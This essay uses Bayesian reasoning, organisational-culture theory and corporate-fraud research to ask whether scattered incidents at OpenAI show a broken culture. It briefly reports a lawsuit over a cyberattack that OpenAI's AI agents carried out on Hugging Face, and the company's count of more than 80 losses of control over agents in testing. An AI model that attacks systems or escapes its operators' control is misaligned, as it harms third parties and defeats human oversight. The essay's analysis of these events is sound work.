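# Inferring a Broken Company Culture from Scattered Misconduct at an AI Company

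## What the question asks and how evidence changes a belief

In the autumn of 2026, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI, where he had worked on safety, and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company's culture is broken, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Some weeks later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that its AI agents had carried out in July. He blamed "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

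Both men infer the company's norms, which they can't observe directly, from other evidence. Norms are the shared habits and expectations that guide people when no rule or order settles what they should do. Robinson had more than three years of work inside the company to go on. Bonta had the attack, a list of other events and whatever the company had told his office. Critics often make a similar inference when reporters uncover several separate bad decisions at a company, concluding that the company routinely makes them. Whether such a conclusion follows depends on exactly what it claims and how strongly each piece of evidence supports it.

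### Three conclusions that critics run together

An incident here is one publicly known event in which a company did wrong, broke its own commitment or let avoidable harm happen. Misconduct is narrower: an incident that involves a culpable decision by people, as opposed to bad luck or honest error. Somebody who hears of several incidents at one company may draw any of these conclusions:

1. Repeated wrongdoing: the company did wrong several times.
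2. Higher proneness: the company commits misconduct more often than comparable companies do, given the same number of occasions for it.
3. A cultural cause: that higher proneness comes from norms that the staff share.

A company can do wrong repeatedly without doing so more often than similar companies. Suppose a company called Corran sells record-keeping software to hospitals and has 20,000 employees. Over five years, reporters find six cases in which its managers backdated a contract so that the sale would count towards an earlier quarter. Suppose reporters also looked just as hard at five competitors of the same size and found five, six, six, six and seven cases. Corran then did wrong about as often as companies of its size and trade usually do, and a hospital that left over the backdating could expect about as much of it from a competitor.

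In another version of this example, the competitors have two cases each, so Corran is three times as prone to backdating as they are, setting luck aside. Corran pays its regional sales managers a large bonus if they reach a quarterly target and no bonus if they miss it by even a day, while the competitors pay a commission on every sale. All six cases came from managers who were just short of the target. Colleagues noticed and complained to the auditors, and the backdating stopped when Corran scrapped the bonus, even though the staff stayed the same. Corran was more prone to backdating because of the bonus, not because of its shared norms.

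If the cause were cultural, the backdating would continue after the bonus ended and appear in departments that never had one. New employees would learn from older ones that the date on a contract is flexible and that it is foolish to mention this to the auditors. The two causes are harder to separate in practice than in this example, because a bonus that runs for fifteen years can leave a habit behind, and the choice of bonus may itself reflect what the people at the top care about. The distinction still matters, because Corran could fix a bonus problem with a memo but not a cultural one.

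Critics seldom separate the conclusions. *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (Goldman, 2024) quotes Daniel Newman, an industry analyst who saw "something endemic" at OpenAI behind one issue after another. He also thought some of the company's problems were common in any startup growing that fast. Both remarks can be true, but together they describe the sort of culture that fast growth tends to produce, and they leave open whether OpenAI was more prone to misconduct than other startups growing at that speed.

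Robinson's charge is similar. He does name a norm, "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", in a passage of his essay reprinted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. Yet according to Mediafax's *Un responsabil cu siguranța de la OpenAI a demisionat*, he also called the recent safety incidents typical of the industry. So he blames norms without claiming that OpenAI is worse than its rivals. Instead, in a radio interview carried in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he compared the company with commercial airports and nuclear power stations. The group of companies chosen for a comparison is called the reference class, and a company can be ordinary in one reference class and alarming in another.

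OpenAI's response to the lawsuit also concerns proneness. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that Bonta had singled the company out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". In that remark he was claiming that a comparison with other laboratories would show little difference. He was not denying that the July attack happened, and he barely addressed the question of norms.

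### Bayes' rule in odds form

A company has a broken culture if its norms regularly produce misconduct or stop it from being reported and corrected. A person's prior probability is how likely they think this is before they learn of the next incident. Ideally it rests on a base rate, the share of comparable companies that have a broken culture. In practice it is often a rough guess, and it helps to state the guess explicitly.

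The other thing one needs is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the incident is if the culture is broken than if it is not. Write B for "the culture is broken" and E for the evidence, here the incident. Bayes' rule, which follows directly from the definition of conditional probability, gives the belief that one should hold after learning E:

P(B given E) = P(E given B) × P(B) / P(E)

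The same formula holds for "not B". Dividing the one equation by the other makes P(E) cancel, which is convenient, since P(E) is usually the hardest quantity to estimate. What remains is the odds form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Odds of 1 to 4 mean one chance for and four against, which is a probability of one in five, or 20%.

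Suppose the prior odds that Corran's culture is broken are 1 to 4, and Corran has an incident that is twice as probable in a broken culture as in a sound one. Multiplying the prior odds by 2 gives new odds of 1 to 2, so the probability that the culture is broken rises from 20% to 33%.

Counting companies gives the same answer without the formula. Suppose 20 of 100 companies like Corran have a broken culture, and such an incident occurs within five years at 60% of those 20 and 30% of the 80 sound ones. Then 12 broken companies and 24 sound ones have an incident, so 33% of the companies with an incident are broken. Of the 64 companies without one, 8 are broken, which is 12.5%. An observer who raises her estimate from 20% to 33% after an incident must therefore lower it to 12.5% if five years pass without one, assuming she would have heard of it. People who update on scandals but never on quiet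 years will eventually conclude that every company they watch has a broken culture.

The odds still favour a sound company, and 33% is lower than many readers will expect, because sound companies were four times as common to begin with and the misconduct is only twice as likely at a rotten one. A second incident with the same ratio would bring the odds to even, and a third would bring them to 2 to 1 in favour of a rotten company, but only if each incident added something that the earlier ones had not already shown. Incidents at a single company often don't.

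"Not broken" also covers several kinds of company, including well-run ones that had bad luck, ones with a badly designed bonus, and ones pushed by competitors to move faster. The probability of an incident in a culture that isn't broken is an average over all of these, weighted by how common each is. Anyone who considers only calm, careful companies will set that probability too low and overestimate how strongly the incident points to a broken culture.

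### How bad an incident is and how much it proves

The rule changes a belief using only the ratio of two probabilities and does not include the size of the harm. The figures below are invented, and each row starts from a prior of 20%.

| Event at Corran | Probability if the culture is broken | Probability if it is sound | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves take a million patient records by a method that no supplier can yet block | 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 21% |
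| Managers ignore a written safety commitment | 60% | 30% | 2 | 33% |
| A team leader falsifies a test log, and four colleagues who know of it keep quiet | 20% | 2% | 10 | 71% |

The theft would be in the news for weeks and patients would suffer from it, but it changes the probability that the culture is broken by only one percentage point, because nearly every supplier in the trade would have had one too. The falsified log changes that probability by 51 points, even though it may have hurt nobody, because it took four people who treated silence as normal. A shocking event can also be rare and still be weak evidence. If a freak disaster strikes one broken company in 1,000 and one sound company in 1,100, the ratio is 1.1, so the disaster is almost no evidence about culture.

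Bonta called the July attack "the predictable result" of OpenAI's culture. Even if a culture of that kind makes such an attack likely, the attack is evidence of that culture only if it would have been less likely at a laboratory with the same models and better norms. Pusateri's reply amounts to saying that it would have been likely there too. But if agents misbehave at every major laboratory, that shows only that such incidents are common among laboratories. To show that they are common in sound cultures, some of those laboratories would need to have sound cultures. Robinson thinks the trouble runs through the whole industry, and on his view similar incidents across laboratories don't clear any of them.

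The severity of an incident is sometimes indirect evidence of a broken culture. Suppose a mistake becomes a disaster only when three separate checks fail. Each check fails one time in ten at a sound company and three times in ten at a broken one, and within either kind of company the checks fail independently. All three fail with probability 1 in 1,000 at the sound company and 27 in 1,000 at the broken one, so the disaster has a likelihood ratio of 27 and raises a prior of 20% to 87%. If there were only one check, the same disaster would have a ratio of 3 and raise the prior to only 43%. The harm is the same in both cases, but the first disaster is stronger evidence because more checks had to fail.

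Robinson told WBOI that airports have enough redundancy that a tired mechanic can push the wrong button without causing a disaster, and that AI companies do not yet have that redundancy. If so, a spectacular failure at an AI company may take only one lapse, so it is weaker evidence about that company's culture than a crash would be about an airline's. The missing checks may themselves be a product of culture, but their absence is separate evidence with its own likelihood ratio.

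Severity still matters when deciding what to do. A regulator may be right to inspect a company that holds a million patient records if it puts the chance of a broken culture there at 21%, and to leave a maker of garden chairs alone at 71%. But the severity of an event is no substitute for estimating how likely the event would be in both a broken culture and a healthy one.

### What outsiders lack

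An outsider is anyone who judges a company without access to its staff, records or meetings. Most people who hold an opinion about OpenAI's culture are outsiders, and California's attorney general, Bonta, is largely one too, even with a subpoena. He wrote in the complaint that the true extent of the company's violations is unknown because of its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations", according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). His office also said that OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions", according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively and has published technical and independent reports. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

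Even a large number of incidents may be of little use to an outsider. Bonta called the July attack one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* traced the figure to OpenAI, which had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. To calculate a rate, an outsider would need the number of tests, since 80 losses of control in 1,000 tests would suggest a very different laboratory from 80 in ten million. They would also need a competitor's figure, counted in the same way.

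Outsiders also mostly see outcomes, but the case for misconduct depends on the decisions behind them. Staff who were involved know whether anyone warned that a test environment was leaky, who heard the warning, and whether the person who ignored it had a reason. Without that knowledge, outsiders can't tell whether an agent escaped because of an honest error or because a manager preferred not to ask.

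Insiders also see what happens when nothing goes wrong. According to The Indian Express, Robinson had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of OpenAI's most advanced models, presumably including some that never made the news as failures. He could compare how people behaved when launches went well and when they went badly. OpenAI replied to him that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. An outsider can sometimes confirm that a pause took place, but someone on the staff can know whether it began with an engineer whose managers welcomed her doubts or with a lawyer after weeks of argument.

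An insider's view also has limits. Robinson knows one company well and its rivals much less, so he is better placed to describe its norms than to judge its proneness to misconduct. He also wasn't a programmer. In Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, a commentary on another of his interviews, the writer valued him as a witness who had seen the work up close, but wondered whether anyone can spend three years in a place without taking on many of its assumptions. An outsider can't simply adopt Robinson's conclusion without having the observations behind it. The outsider knows only that a senior safety employee left and wrote such an essay. The likelihood ratio for that evidence depends on how often people in his position leave sound companies and write the same thing.

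## What organisational culture is and when it counts as broken

Robinson could describe OpenAI's norms because he had watched people follow them for more than three years. To judge an account like his, an outsider needs to know what the witness should look for. Organisational culture is the shared assumptions and norms that shape what members of an organisation do when no rule or order decides it. This definition is more useful than the informal one that CASA, Australia's aviation regulator, offers pilots in *Safety culture* (2021), "the way we do things around here". The informal definition is too loose, because it would count the backdating of contracts by Corran's managers as culture even in the version of that example where a bonus explained all of it.

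### Three levels of culture

The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein gave the standard account of organisational culture in *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (2010). He sorted culture into three levels by how easily a visitor can see them. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker he advised for many years, offers an example of each.

- **Artifacts** are whatever a visitor sees and hears, including the offices, the jargon, the organisation chart, the published list of values and the staff's behaviour. Digital's engineers interrupted and shouted at one another in meetings.
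- **Espoused beliefs and values** are what members say they ought to do. Digital's staff said that an employee should "do the right thing" even if the boss disagreed.
- **Basic underlying assumptions** are beliefs that members take so much for granted that they no longer notice them. At Digital, people assumed that nobody, however senior, could know whether an idea was good until others had tried to demolish it.

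At first he took the shouting for bad manners and tried, with little effect, to teach the engineers to listen to each other. He later saw that the shouting was how they tested ideas.

Schein warns that it is "especially dangerous" to infer assumptions from artifacts alone, because observers project their own feelings onto what they see. Somebody who associates informality with idleness will think a relaxed office is inefficient. The warning applies to critics of AI companies, since publicly known incidents are behaviour, and behaviour is an artifact. The inference is still possible, though. A critic who projects has in effect considered only one explanation of the behaviour. Using a likelihood ratio remedies this, because she must ask how probable the same behaviour would be under other assumptions.

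Schein also explains how an assumption forms. In his example, sales fall at a young company and a manager proposes more advertising. Her colleagues treat this as her opinion and argue about it. If they try it several times and sales recover each time, they gradually forget that anyone doubted it. After that, a new employee who questions the advertising budget seems strange to them.

Robinson's charge that OpenAI's staff are too optimistic about solving problems as they arise fits this account well. A laboratory that has released a dozen models and patched the faults afterwards has had a dozen experiences suggesting that this is safe. If Schein is right, that success would make the optimism hard to question, and a good sign that it had become an assumption would be that colleagues found a doubter odd rather than mistaken.

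### What stated values reveal

Stated values can differ sharply from the norms that people follow. Hewlett-Packard praised consensus and teamwork under the name "The HP Way", but according to Schein, engineers in its computer division found they had to be competitive and political to get ahead. He thought such conflicts were the best place to start looking for the deeper culture. In a passage quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, he advises investigators to find where practice differs from stated values, and then to work out what drives the practice.

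The economists Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales studied the values that large American companies advertise. Of S&P 500 companies, 85% had a section of their website about their culture, and 80% advertised innovation as a value (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *The Value of Corporate Culture*, 2014). To find out what employees thought, the economists used surveys that the Great Place to Work Institute had conducted at more than 1,000 companies (Chicago Booth Review, 2014). In an early draft, *The Value of Corporate Values* (2011), they reported that a company's advertised values were uncorrelated with those its employees, or even its managers, held.

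Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales's published paper, *The value of corporate culture* (2015), is mainly about financial performance. Proclaimed values appeared irrelevant to performance, but companies performed better when employees saw their top managers as trustworthy and ethical. Publicly traded companies were less able to sustain integrity.

Klein (2013), in *Guiso, Sapienza, and Zingales on Corporate Culture*, points out that the data on integrity and performance come from a single point in time, so they can't show whether integrity leads to success or success leads staff to think well of their bosses. Good performance also isn't the same as good conduct, since a company can profit from cheating. The research does support giving mission statements little weight as evidence. If companies whose staff lack integrity advertise it as often as other companies do, the advertising has a likelihood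 ratio of 1, meaning it isn't evidence either way. Anonymous answers from employees are better evidence, but outsiders seldom see them.

### Safety culture after Chernobyl

Safety culture is the part of organisational culture that governs how people notice, report and act on risk. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced the term in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident, but left its meaning open. The group's 1991 report, *Safety Culture*, defined it as the characteristics and attitudes which ensure that safety issues receive, "as an overriding priority", the attention their significance warrants.

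The group expected every plant manager to reply "But this is what we do already". It therefore argued that procedures are not enough if people follow them mechanically, and that assessors should use tangible signs to test the underlying attitudes. For a plant, it wrote some of those signs as questions that the operators could ask themselves.

The changing diagnosis of Chernobyl should caution anyone diagnosing a culture from outside. The advisory group's 1986 report relied on Soviet representatives, who had made scapegoats of the plant's operators, according to Nuclear Engineering International. When better information emerged, the group shifted its emphasis from the operators' actions to the faulty design of the control rods and safety systems, according to the IAEA's summary of *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993). It also found failings in how the whole Soviet nuclear industry regulated and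 managed safety. *Much ado about safety culture* (2006) quotes a passage that attributes the accident to "deficient safety culture, not only at the Chernobyl plant", but throughout the bodies that designed, operated and regulated Soviet reactors.

So the story about who had broken which rules turned out to be partly wrong, and critics kept the diagnosis but applied it to a larger group of people. They were probably right to do so, given what had come out about the industry. But if critics will blame culture whichever story turns out to be true, an outsider learns very little when they do. They need to say in advance which facts would count against the diagnosis.

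The British psychologist James Reason made the idea easier to check by dividing a safe culture into five parts:

- In an **informed culture**, the people who run a system know how it could currently fail.
- In a **reporting culture**, staff report their own errors and near misses.
- In a **just culture**, managers don't punish honest mistakes but do punish recklessness, and everybody knows where the line is.
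- In a **flexible culture**, authority passes to whoever has the relevant expertise when the pressure rises, whatever their rank.
- In a **learning culture**, the organisation draws the right conclusions from its reports and changes what it does.

The parts depend on each other. Staff won't report errors if they expect punishment, and managers can't learn from errors that nobody reports. He estimates that aviation organisations that try to separate honest mistakes from reckless ones judge only about a tenth of the actions behind accidents to be culpable. If AI companies are similar, most of what goes wrong at them isn't misconduct, and a company that punished every error would soon stop receiving reports.

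Reason (1998) also argued in *Achieving a safe culture* that culture is unusually capable of causing large accidents, because it reaches everywhere and can open gaps in several defences at once. In the earlier example, a disaster needed three checks to fail. Each check at the broken company failed three times in ten, and because the failures were independent, all three failed together 27 times in 1,000. Suppose instead that everyone there hurries through a third of the projects, and that each check fails nine times in ten on those projects and never on the others. Each check still fails three times in ten overall, but all three now fail together 243 times in 1,000. A deadline in a customer's contract could cause the same hurry, so when several defences fail together, they probably share a cause, but that cause need not be a norm.

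### The EU's indicators of a healthy risk culture

AI developers have something close to an official definition in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may comply by other means, and the Commission was due to begin enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called its safety and security chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects leading developers to test and secure their models.

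Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commit to promoting "a healthy risk culture". The chapter gives seven example indicators, which concern systemic risk, meaning the large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. The right-hand column below is an estimate of what someone outside the company could confirm.

| Indicator | What an outsider can usually confirm |
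|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework clearly to staff | Public statements only |
| Staff can speak clearly about decisions on systemic risk and challenge them | Little, unless somebody leaves and talks |
| Staff who assess risk have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking | Sometimes the reporting lines, rarely the pay |
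| Anonymous surveys find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework | Only what the company publishes |
| Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts properly on the reports | Very little |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find | Often the policy itself |
| Nobody retaliates against people who, on reasonable grounds, inform the authorities about systemic risks | Some cases, if the person sues or goes public |

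A written policy is the easiest indicator for an outsider to check, but a company with bad norms can publish one as easily as any other company. The more revealing indicators, such as whether anyone acts on internal reports, are the hardest to see. The drafters offer the seven indicators as examples and don't say how many a company must meet. Because the indicators cover only systemic risk, a company could meet all of them while its sales staff lied to customers.

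### Policy, pay, staffing and the person in charge

Official bodies disagree about what culture includes. The IAEA group counted management structures, resources and rewards as parts of safety culture. The EU code puts responsibilities and resources in separate measures but keeps incentives under risk culture. On the widest definition, almost any failure inside a company is a failure of culture, so calling it one explains nothing. The narrower definition, based on shared norms, does not fit every failure. If the behaviour would stop once somebody changed the rule, the bonus, the headcount or the chief executive, shared norms weren't sustaining it.

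Written policy is the hardest of these to separate from culture at Chernobyl. Several vital operating policies had never been written down, so the operators did not break them when they put the reactor into a dangerously unstable condition, according to an account quoted in Aerossurance's *Chernobyl*. The organisation that ran the plant also had not learned how dangerous this type of reactor was at low power. The missing rule explains what the operators did if they would have obeyed a clear one, but the cause was cultural if they would have ignored it as soon as the test fell behind schedule. Nobody can now test this, so a critic who blames the operators' norms is assuming that they would have ignored the rule.

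Corran's bonus is already an example of pay as the cause, because the backdating stopped when the bonus did. Staffing could be the cause at an AI laboratory where two reviewers receive forty safety reports a week and leave most of them unread. If the company hires six more reviewers and they read the reports, the problem was too few people. If the new reviewers instead learn from the first two within a month to tick the box without reading, the problem was a norm. The executives who kept only two reviewers for three years while hiring 200 salespeople may also have a norm of their own about what matters. In that case the culture to examine is theirs, and the reviewers may be conscientious.

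Uber is a useful case for examining the role of a leader's character. In 2016, hackers took data on 57 million Uber passengers and drivers. The company's security chief, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay them $100,000 and did not tell the regulator that was already investigating Uber's security. The chief executive, Travis Kalanick, resigned in June 2017 over other scandals. His successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, asked about the breach, and Sullivan gave him a summary that, according to American prosecutors, left out important facts. Khosrowshahi found out, disclosed the breach and dismissed Sullivan. A jury convicted Sullivan of obstruction in 2022.

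The concealment continued after Kalanick stepped down, so his character can't be the whole explanation. It ended within months of a new boss arriving, which is faster than one would expect if the whole company had thought it normal. The best guess is that a small group had a norm of secrecy, or that one man made the decision and his subordinates were reluctant to contradict him.

A leader's character and a company's culture also become harder to tell apart over time. Schein argues that a founder's beliefs become everyone's assumptions if acting on them keeps working. Replacing a reckless founder in the first year might end the recklessness, but by the tenth year he has hired and promoted people who agree with him, so replacing him might change very little.

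### The objection that a company has no single mind

Some people who follow OpenAI closely complain that its critics treat it as if it had a single will, and never ask what the people inside it wanted or what incentives they faced. In their view, what looks like the company's character may be the result of a few researchers pursuing a promising method and executives later commercialising it in the obvious way.

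The objection has support in organisational research. In 1983, Joanne Martin and Caren Siehl described the division that John DeLorean ran at General Motors as a counterculture. Managers elsewhere in the company showed deference by meeting their superiors at the airport, and DeLorean refused to. Martin later distinguished between the views that an organisation has one culture, that it has several subcultures, and that its members agree about very little for long. Glendon and Stanton's *Perspectives on Safety Culture* likewise describes a "bottom up" approach that allows for subcultures within one organisation.

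Subcultures within a company can share a fault. After a fatal explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel examined the company's five US refineries. It found that each had its own safety culture, and that all five had significant problems, some of them similar. So finding different cultures inside a company doesn't show that the company as a whole is in good order.

A deeper version of the objection is that only people have judgements and motives, so a company can't be reckless or dishonest. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit reply in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can hold a position that isn't simply the sum of its members' views. Suppose three managers must release a model if, and only if, its testing is complete and its safeguards work.

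| | Testing is complete | Safeguards work | Release the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the three managers vote on the two conditions separately, both pass and the company releases a model that two of them think it should hold back. If they follow the majority on every question, including whether to release, the company contradicts itself. List and Pettit proved that no procedure that treats all members alike and all questions alike can turn every possible set of consistent individual views into a consistent group view. To be consistent, a group must sometimes hold a position that most of its members reject, so it makes sense to ask what the group thinks as well as what its members think.

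This answers the claim that a company can't have a position, but it doesn't show that a company can have a culture, because the managers' mistake came from a voting procedure that a memo could change. The philosopher Miranda Fricker's account of institutional virtues and vices comes closer to describing a culture. She argues that members can jointly commit themselves, as members, to an aim or value that some of them don't privately hold. Such commitments can give an institution an ethos, and the institution has a vice when it culpably lapses in that ethos or in putting it into practice. On this view, a laboratory could be reckless even if none of its employees were. Each engineer might privately want a test to run for another week but expect the others to think a delay disloyal, so nobody asks for one.

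The philosophers don't say how many of a company's 5,000 employees must go along with a norm before it belongs to the company, or whether one bad department is enough. They also don't explain how an outsider could tell a joint commitment from private commitments that happen to coincide. The sensible response to the monolith objection is to say which group holds the norm. "OpenAI is reckless" is hard to assess, but witnesses could confirm or deny that "the people who approve launches at OpenAI treat unfinished tests as acceptable". That claim is also a charge against the company if those people decide what it releases and nobody above them stops the practice.

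### A test for a broken culture

Someone who says that a company's culture is broken should be able to answer yes to four questions:

1. Can she state the norm in a sentence, such as "nobody delays a launch for an unfinished test", and name the group that holds it?
2. Does the group pass the norm on and enforce it, so that newcomers pick it up without an order and people who defy it lose influence or their jobs?
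3. Would the behaviour outlast a new rule, a different bonus, more staff or a new chief executive?
4. Does the norm lead to misconduct, or to silence about it, in the ordinary run of work and not just in one emergency?

A company can meet the test without being worse than its rivals, because a whole trade can have broken norms, as the Soviet nuclear industry apparently did. Whether it is worse than its rivals is the question of proneness. An outsider will rarely be able to say firmly that a company meets the test. Someone who is 80% sure of each of the four answers should be only 41% sure of all four (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41) if her doubts are unrelated. Usually they are related, because the same witness or document supports several answers, and her confidence should then be between 41% and 80%.

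Corran's culture counts as broken in the version of the example where the backdating continues after the bonus ends. In the other version it does not, because of the third question. In his charge against OpenAI, Robinson names a norm that its staff could recognise. To support the charge further, he or another witness would have to show what happened to less optimistic colleagues, and whether the optimism led people to break commitments or only made them cheerful about their work.

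## How common misconduct is and what a count of incidents shows

Most critics have no witness like Robinson, only a list of incidents. They can't tell whether the list is long without knowing how long an ordinary company's would be. That is hard to find out because companies hide misconduct and much of it never becomes public, but researchers have found ways to estimate the hidden part, especially for fraud.

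### What the collapse of Arthur Andersen exposed

In 2001, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of America's large listed companies. One client was the energy company Enron, whose accounting scandal that autumn also brought down Andersen. Andersen's other clients had to hire new auditors, who were afraid of missing another Enron. Journalists also searched those companies for the next scandal, as did short sellers, who profit when a share price falls.

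Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used this burst of scrutiny to estimate the detection rate, the share of actual incidents that become known to outsiders. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other American companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted only frauds that came to light between December 2001 and the end of 2003 and had begun before that period, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them.

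Suppose, in round numbers, that 6 in every 100 former Andersen clients are found to have cheated, compared with 2 in every 100 other companies. If both groups cheated equally often, and the new scrutiny exposed every cheat among the former clients, then the true rate for both is 6 in 100. Normal detection therefore catches 2 of every 6 cheats, or one third.

One of the calculation's two assumptions is that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies. The economists did not find Andersen's clients significantly worse on any of eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting for 1998 to 2000. They compared the two groups again for 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded, and found no significant difference.

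The economists assume that the scrutiny exposed every fraud, which they acknowledge is almost certainly false. This assumption makes their estimate of hidden fraud too low, so they call it a lower bound. Enron also made the auditors of other companies more careful, which narrows the gap between the groups and also biases the estimate downward.

The detection rate was 0.29 for frauds that auditors caught, 0.34 for corrected accounts, 0.47 for securities fraud lawsuits and 0.52 for enforcement releases by the SEC, the American markets regulator. The best estimate, 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), pools the auditor-caught frauds with the corrected accounts, because new auditors were most likely to find those.

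In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing 3.4% by the detection rate of 0.33 gives an estimate that 10% were committing securities fraud, detected or not, with an interval of 7% to 14%. The interval accounts for uncertainty in the detection rate but takes both assumptions as given. If the scrutiny had exposed only 80% of the frauds at Andersen's former clients, the estimate would be about 13%.

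"Fraud" here means an allegation that a company settled for at least $3 million. The cases settled before a verdict, so no court decided whether anyone intended to deceive, and some may have been honest errors. The data are also 20 years old and mostly concern misleading investors, which is only one kind of misconduct possible at an AI company.

The estimate still gives some idea of how common fraud is. The 241 detected frauds behind the 3.4% lasted about two years each. If the hidden ones lasted as long, about 5% of large companies start a fraud each year. At that rate, about 40% would start at least one in a decade if frauds were spread randomly across companies. The true share is probably lower because some companies commit several, but one securities fraud in ten years is weak evidence that a large company is worse than its peers.

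### What companies find in their own files

In *The frequency of corporate misconduct*, Soltes (2019) examined confidential records that three Fortune 500 companies, among America's largest by revenue, gave him. The companies had an average of about 96,000 employees, and none had recently faced criminal or serious civil sanctions.

In 2017, these companies confirmed an average of 128 cases of misconduct each, or more than two a week, according to extracts in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Study Finds Major Corporations Engage in Wrongdoing Twice A Week*. Violation Tracker, a public database, listed an average of two violations per company for that year. For companies in general, Soltes estimated that the broadest public records would show one violation every 1,586 days, or a little over four years.

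Three companies are a small sample, so he checked the figure against data from NAVEX, which runs hotlines where staff report wrongdoing at 5,779 companies. Those companies received 1.4 reports for every 100 employees, which would mean 1,344 a year at a company with 96,000. About 18.5% of the reports concerned corporate misconduct as he defined it, and investigators confirmed half of all reports. That gives 124 confirmed cases a year, close to his figure of 128.

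Of the 128 cases, 18 are bribery, 16 are fraud in accounting or financial reporting, and 94 are other misconduct, such as environmental violations, abuses of workers' rights and supply chain violations. The two-a-week figure is for "financial misconduct" in the extracts but just "misconduct" in the published abstract. The broader word is more accurate, since only 34 of the cases are bribery or fraud.

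These counts group cases by type rather than by the culprit's rank. A sales manager bribing a customs officer is much weaker evidence about a company's leaders than a chief executive breaking a public promise. Many of the 128 cases probably happened well below the top, since one purpose of a hotline is to let senior managers learn about things they don't know. A bad decision by the executives themselves may never be recorded, because the people who would investigate it work for them.

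Pointing out that large companies have 128 cases of misconduct a year is a fair reply to a critic who lists only lapses by junior staff, but it is no defence of an AI company whose leaders broke five commitments.

The contrast between 128 and two does not necessarily contradict a detection rate of one third, because the two studies count different things. Dyck and colleagues counted frauds serious enough to produce a settlement of at least $3 million, whereas Soltes counted every case that a company confirmed, including many that it could handle quietly. Serious misconduct is probably easier for outsiders to discover, although the chance of discovery also differs between companies.

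A large internal count can be a good sign, because a company can confirm a case only after staff report a problem and someone investigates it. OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control over its agents is also an internal count, so it can't fairly be compared with the handful of incidents that newspapers have reported at another laboratory.

### Repeat offenders and exposure

The Californian utility PG&E shows why repeated wrongdoing makes people suspect a deeper problem. In 2010, one of its gas pipelines exploded and killed eight people. A jury convicted the company of several felonies in 2016, after prosecutors presented evidence that it had failed to address known threats to its pipelines. Less than two years after the company was sentenced, its power lines started a wildfire that killed 86 people. *The Cost of Doing Business* (Lund and Sarin, 2020), a draft study of corporate crime,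 opens with this case.

The published paper *Corporate Crime and Punishment* traces federal prosecutions of listed companies from 2001 to 2018. Merging prosecutions for the same wrongdoing left 348 prosecutions of 272 parent companies. Of these companies, 221 were prosecuted once and 51, or 18.7%, more than once. That percentage covers only companies prosecuted at least once, so the share of all companies prosecuted more than once is far lower.

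If the 348 prosecutions had fallen at random on 5,226 companies, the number listed in the United States in 2004 according to Dyck and colleagues, only about 11 companies would have faced more than one. The comparison is rough because the prosecuted companies include foreign ones, but the actual number, 51, is far too high for chance alone. Some companies must be much more likely than others to face prosecution.

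The repeat offenders were also much larger than the one-time offenders. In 2019, the advocacy group Public Citizen found a similar pattern. Of the 38 repeat offenders it identified, 36 were on Forbes's list of the world's 2,000 largest companies.

Lund and Sarin suggest several reasons why repeat offenders tend to be large companies. Large companies have more employees and do more business, so they have more opportunities to offend. They may be harder to police internally, and prosecutors may pursue them more eagerly because a famous defendant brings more attention. Fines may also deter them less, since the average fine was 0.22% of assets for repeat offenders and 16.84% for one-time offenders.

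A company's exposure is its number of opportunities for misconduct, which grows with staff, products and years. Soltes's three companies confirmed about 1.3 cases per 1,000 employees in 2017. At that rate, Corran, the software company with 20,000 employees, would have about 133 cases of all kinds in five years, and a competitor with 2,000 employees would have about 13. Corran would look ten times worse on a raw count, though employees at the two companies would be equally likely to commit misconduct.

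Acquisitions can also make a company's record misleading. Lund and Sarin assigned a subsidiary's prosecution to its parent if the parent owned it when the case was settled, even if the misconduct happened before the acquisition. This makes sense for a study of fines, but a critic inferring culture from the same list would in those cases be blaming the parent's norms for another company's conduct.

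Headcount isn't always the right measure of exposure. Broken promises about safety testing depend more on how many models a company launches, and leaks of customer data depend more on how many customers it has. An AI company with few employees and hundreds of millions of users therefore has little exposure to expenses fraud but a great deal to privacy failures.

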